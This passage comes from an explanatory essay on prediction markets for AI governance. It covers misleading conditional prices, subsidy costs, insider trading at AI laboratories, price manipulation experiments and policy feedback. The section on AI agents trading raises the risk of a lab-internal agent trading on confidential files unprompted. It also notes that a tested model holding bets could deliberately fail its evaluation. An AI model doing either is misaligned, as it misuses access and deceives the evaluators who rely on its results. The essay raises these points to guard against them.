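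Even perfectly accurate prices in these markets can mislead. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very risky or fairly safe, and a proposed law would cut the chance of an incident from 40% to 30% in the risky case and from 10% to 5% in the safe one. Legislators notice warning signs, so they pass the law 80% of the time in the risky case and 20% of the time in the safe one. The correct prices for an incident are then 25% if the law passes and 16% if it doesn't. The law seems to add nine percentage points of risk, although it reduces risk in both cases.

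Better traders can't fix this, since both prices are correct answers to the questions in the contracts. If legislators decided by lottery, the prices would be 17.5% and 25%, which is the comparison they need. A government might randomize a small pilot scheme, but probably not a national law.

### One capability question

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an independent evaluator will report by the end of next year that an AI system can complete software projects that take a skilled engineer two weeks. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising plans when AI can complete multiweek software projects. The regulator opens an LMSR market at 50% with b at 100, and AI agents that read the published test results estimate the probability at 60%.

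One argument for admitting AI traders is that they cover obscure questions cheaply. They could cover this question, but an agent that moves the price from 50% to 60% expects to earn only about $2, which might not pay for its research. The regulator could buy the same forecast for about the same amount.

AI traders should also correct obvious mistakes, and the argument for this is stronger. If people misread a news story and push the price down to 30%, the first agent to bring it back to 60% expects to earn about $19. The agent could correct the price overnight, before an official saw it.

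The remaining argument is that cheap machine forecasts let the subsidy go to people with private knowledge. An engineer could test current models on real two-week projects for, say, $500. Suppose her results are equally likely to raise the estimate to 90% or lower it to 30%. If the market opens at 60%, her expected reward is about $20, so b would have to be about 2,440 to cover her costs. The regulator would then need a reserve of about $2,200. It could instead pay her $500 to run the test. A market is worth the extra expense mainly when the regulator doesn't know who has useful evidence or which test to order.

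On this question, AI traders barely reduce the profit from human investigation, although critics worry that they will make such work unprofitable. Without the agents, the engineer would have expected to earn $22.50 from an opening price of 50%, and the agents reduce that by only $2. The loss is much larger when public documents settle most of the question, as in the export-rules example.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. Every agent is likely to extrapolate from the same few test results, so adding more agents barely helps. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. If the evaluator runs out of hard tasks, all the agents could misjudge the trend together. The agents may also read each other's work without recognizing it. For example, language models drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' text, with human researchers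 directing and checking it.

The price might then reflect only the models' forecast. If it stays at 60% for a month, the regulator has only weak evidence that well-informed people agree, because with b at 100, someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to earn only about $2 by trading.

### Laboratory staff with inside knowledge

The people with the best evidence on the two-week question have seen unreleased models at work, and some employees of AI companies seem to trade on what they know. OpenAI fired one for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired. OpenAI has not disclosed the trades.

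In other cases, the timing of bets raised suspicions of insider trading. In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, as Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets*, a summary by the news aggregator Ground News, mentions 13 new accounts that bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a browser. Some of these traders could have followed rumors or guessed well.

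The largest insider trading case at an AI developer involves search rankings rather than AI models. US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with fraud and money laundering over Polymarket trades that made more than $1.2 million, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. They allege that he traded on confidential data showing which people Google's users had searched for most. The account risked about $2.75 million, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Google had placed the engineer on leave. His lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

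Employers have responded with rules. OpenAI forbids staff to use confidential information for personal gain, explicitly including on prediction markets. Apple restricted its employees' participation in these markets in November 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

If a regulator subsidizes a market on laboratory secrets, the price will include the best evidence only if people break their employers' rules, and the regulator will then be paying them to breach confidentiality. A regulator with legal powers could instead require the laboratory to report its test results. Sarma and colleagues recommend that laboratories track how far AI is automating their own research, in formats they could share if necessary. Sarma and colleagues expect outsiders' guesses from indirect signals to be much less reliable.

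Some insiders can also change the outcome they are betting on. A manager who has bet against a model's release by Friday can delay it until Monday. In its study of political markets, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective rates the risk of insider trading as highest when a small group decides on behalf of an institution. Laboratories also decide whether to release a model in this way.

Inside knowledge is more valuable when a contract names a precise date. In the Collective's sample of 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, "yes" cost an average of 10 cents when the contract named a single day and 43 cents when it covered more than a week. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet makes a profit of $9,000 on a single-day contract and about $1,300 on a longer one. A regulator that needs to know only whether a model will be released this quarter should therefore ask about the whole quarter rather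 than a specific day.

### AI agents trading on their own developers

An AI agent may also have a connection to the answer. For example, if an agent built on a Google model trades on whether Google will top the leaderboard, its training might have made it favor Google or avoid appearing to. A sponsor could easily check this by giving the model the same evidence with the companies' names swapped. If the model's forecast for a company is eight percentage points higher when that company is labelled "Google", the sponsor shouldn't use the model to set the opening price.

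Agents that work inside a laboratory present a different risk because they may have access to its confidential files. If an employee asks such an agent to manage a personal trading account, the agent could trade on information in those files without being told to. Company rules written for people may not clearly cover this.

On the two-week question, the evaluator could be testing the same system that trades. If that system held "no" contracts and knew about them during the test, it would have a financial reason to fail. Keeping trading accounts separate from test environments should prevent this. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict, and so should the models a sponsor relies on.

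### How little it costs to move a thin price

The best evidence on manipulation comes from Manifold, whose automated market makers resemble a sponsor's market more closely than an order book does. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets, many of them about AI, to three groups. They raised the price by five points in one group, lowered it by five points in another and left the third alone. Each trade cost at most 200 mana, then worth $2 in charitable donations, so the whole experiment cost at most about $1,100.

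The pushes opened a ten-point gap between the first two groups. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The effect faded faster in markets with more traders, more comments or a matching question on Metaculus. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

Economists had often argued that other traders would quickly undo such pushes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarizes a 2009 model by Hanson and Oprea that goes further, in which a manipulator makes it more profitable to be informed and can make the price more accurate. In the earlier example from Kyle's model, where research costs each trader $10, a manipulator might double the typical size of uninformed orders. If market makers can't tell which way the manipulator is pushing, six traders can cover their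 costs instead of four, and the price reflects 86% of what they know instead of 80%.

Both results can be right, because correcting a small push pays little. The next table shows the cost of pushing up the price on the two-week question, assuming the correct probability is 60% and b is 100. On average, whoever corrects the price gains what the manipulator loses.

| Price after the push | Manipulator's outlay | Expected reward for correcting it |
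|---|---|---|
| 65% | $13.40 | $0.54 |
| 70% | $28.80 | $2.26 |
| 80% | $69.30 | $10.50 |

An AI agent that spends $2 on research would correct the largest push and ignore the smallest. Agents also treat the price as evidence, so one that estimates 60%, sees a price of 65% and gives its own estimate a third of the weight will move the price only to about 63%. Rasooly and Rozzi similarly suggest that their five-point pushes lasted because the new prices looked plausible.

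The experiment's trades took place between December 2023 and April 2024, when Manifold already had many bots but language models were much weaker. Today's agents would probably correct more of the price changes those trades caused, though nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. Markets with a matching Metaculus question recovered faster, which suggests that publishing an independent forecast beside the price is an easy defense.

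A trader can also manipulate the event that settles the contract. Dai and colleagues studied Polymarket's contract on whether Bitcoin would rise over five minutes. After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow for Bitcoin on the exchange Binance jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. They classified the 10% of periods with the most unusual flow as manipulated. In those periods, when a late push went against a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods.

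Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as manipulators, which made $8.2 million in two months, mostly from retail traders. They chose these accounts by their profits and had no direct evidence of intent. But the pattern largely disappeared when Polymarket began settling on a 60-second average. Accounts that met the same definition in the 79 days before the change made $7.4 million in that period and $8,000 in the 79 days after.

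An AI leaderboard that an exchange checks once, at a known time, may have a similar weakness. Someone with a large position could organize a burst of votes just before the check. Averaging the ranking over a week would make this harder. A sponsor should worry even more about a contract that settles on a laboratory's test of its own model.

### Questions that take years to settle

Traders leave larger pricing errors uncorrected when a question resolves further in the future, because they could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and a savings account pays 4% a year. Buying the contract beats saving only if its expected payout is more than 62.4 cents when it resolves in one year, or more than 73 cents when it resolves in five.

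Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on the contracts people hold. At the time of Maresca's (2026) study, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. The study tested the idea in 400 simulated order-book markets, each with ten GPT-5.2 agents trading on an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%. Without interest, the final price missed the true chance by 2.0 points on average when the event was four days away and 2.8 points when two years away. Paying interest cut the two-year error to 2.1 points.

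Interest had a larger effect on participation. At the end of the two-year markets, agents held 62% of their wealth in contracts with interest, compared with 17% without it. Maresca suggests this could make long-term markets harder to manipulate.

The simulation may understate the problem in real markets. Maresca cites a study of the exchange Intrade that found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points on contracts with more than 100 days left. Some of that error may reflect how little people knew about distant events, whereas each simulated agent had the results of 200 random draws from the true probability. No AI trader has evidence that good about what models will do in 2028, and paying interest can only encourage traders to use the evidence they already have.

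### When policy reacts to the price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a serious AI incident occurs, and the chance of one is 60% if the government does nothing and 20% if it tightens its rules. Officials announce that they will tighten the rules if the contract's price goes above 50 cents. At any price above 50 cents, traders expect tighter rules, so the contract is worth only 20 cents. At any price of 50 cents or less, they expect the government to do nothing, so the contract is worth 60 cents. No price can therefore match the chance of an incident after the government responds to that price.

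A gradual response avoids this contradiction. If each extra point on the price leads to measures that reduce the risk by half a point, a price of 40% is correct. But that price already includes the expected response, so an official who read it as the risk without new measures would do too little.

The price can also make the predicted outcome more likely, as *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns about forecasts in general. A laboratory might hurry its own release if the market price implies an 80% chance that a rival will reach some capability by June. Nechepurenko accepts that evidence for such effects is mixed, and expects them to be stronger among officials, donors and journalists than among voters. People don't necessarily follow the most accurate price. Nechepurenko cites a comparison of markets during the 2024 US election cycle in which the most visible platform was the least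 accurate.

A governance body can limit the feedback from prices to outcomes by asking about capabilities instead of harm, since new rules usually take longer to change what models can do than how companies deploy them. It can also avoid tying a decision to one published price. If officials treat a price of 50% as a reason to hold an inquiry, someone who manipulates the price to that level can trigger the inquiry but not the decision itself.

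### When to ask the models directly

Models can answer questions that no market covers, including confidential questions, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A regulator considering whether to suspend a company's model can't open a public market on the consequences without revealing its plans. But it can ask several models in an afternoon, if it trusts the companies running them to keep the question confidential or runs them on its own computers.

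Asking several models for forecasts is also better than using a market when nearly all the evidence is public, or when the only people with more evidence are insiders who can't legally trade. The regulator can ask each model to explain its forecast and what evidence would change it, whereas a market price comes without an explanation. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its forecast, but the regulator can at least check the facts in it. The models should come from different developers and shouldn't see each other's answers or a market price before they forecast.

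A market makes more sense when useful knowledge is scattered among people whom the regulator can't identify but who can lawfully trade on it. For example, engineers at many companies might each know whether AI agents are completing long projects where they work, though some would need their employer's permission to use that knowledge. The regulator should still get the models' forecast first and open the market at that forecast.

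Before relying on a price for an AI question, a governance body should check the following:

- **What settles the contract.** It should read the full rules, find out who controls the test or ranking, and ask whether a trader or laboratory could change the result.
- **How much a push would cost.** If moving the price across the point where the decision changes takes $30, the price shouldn't decide a $2 million question.
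- **Who corrects mistakes.** The expected reward for correcting an error that matters should be larger than the cost of finding it.
- **What the price adds to the models' forecast.** On similar questions that have already resolved, the body can test whether the two together predict better than the models alone. If they don't, it could save the subsidy.
- **How many independent sources there are.** Forty accounts may all be using one model or reading one article.
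- **Whether policy is already in the price.** Traders may expect new rules, and a conditional price may reflect the circumstances in which legislators would pass a law.
- **How long traders must wait.** On a question that runs for years without interest, a price several points from the right value may not attract anyone to correct it.
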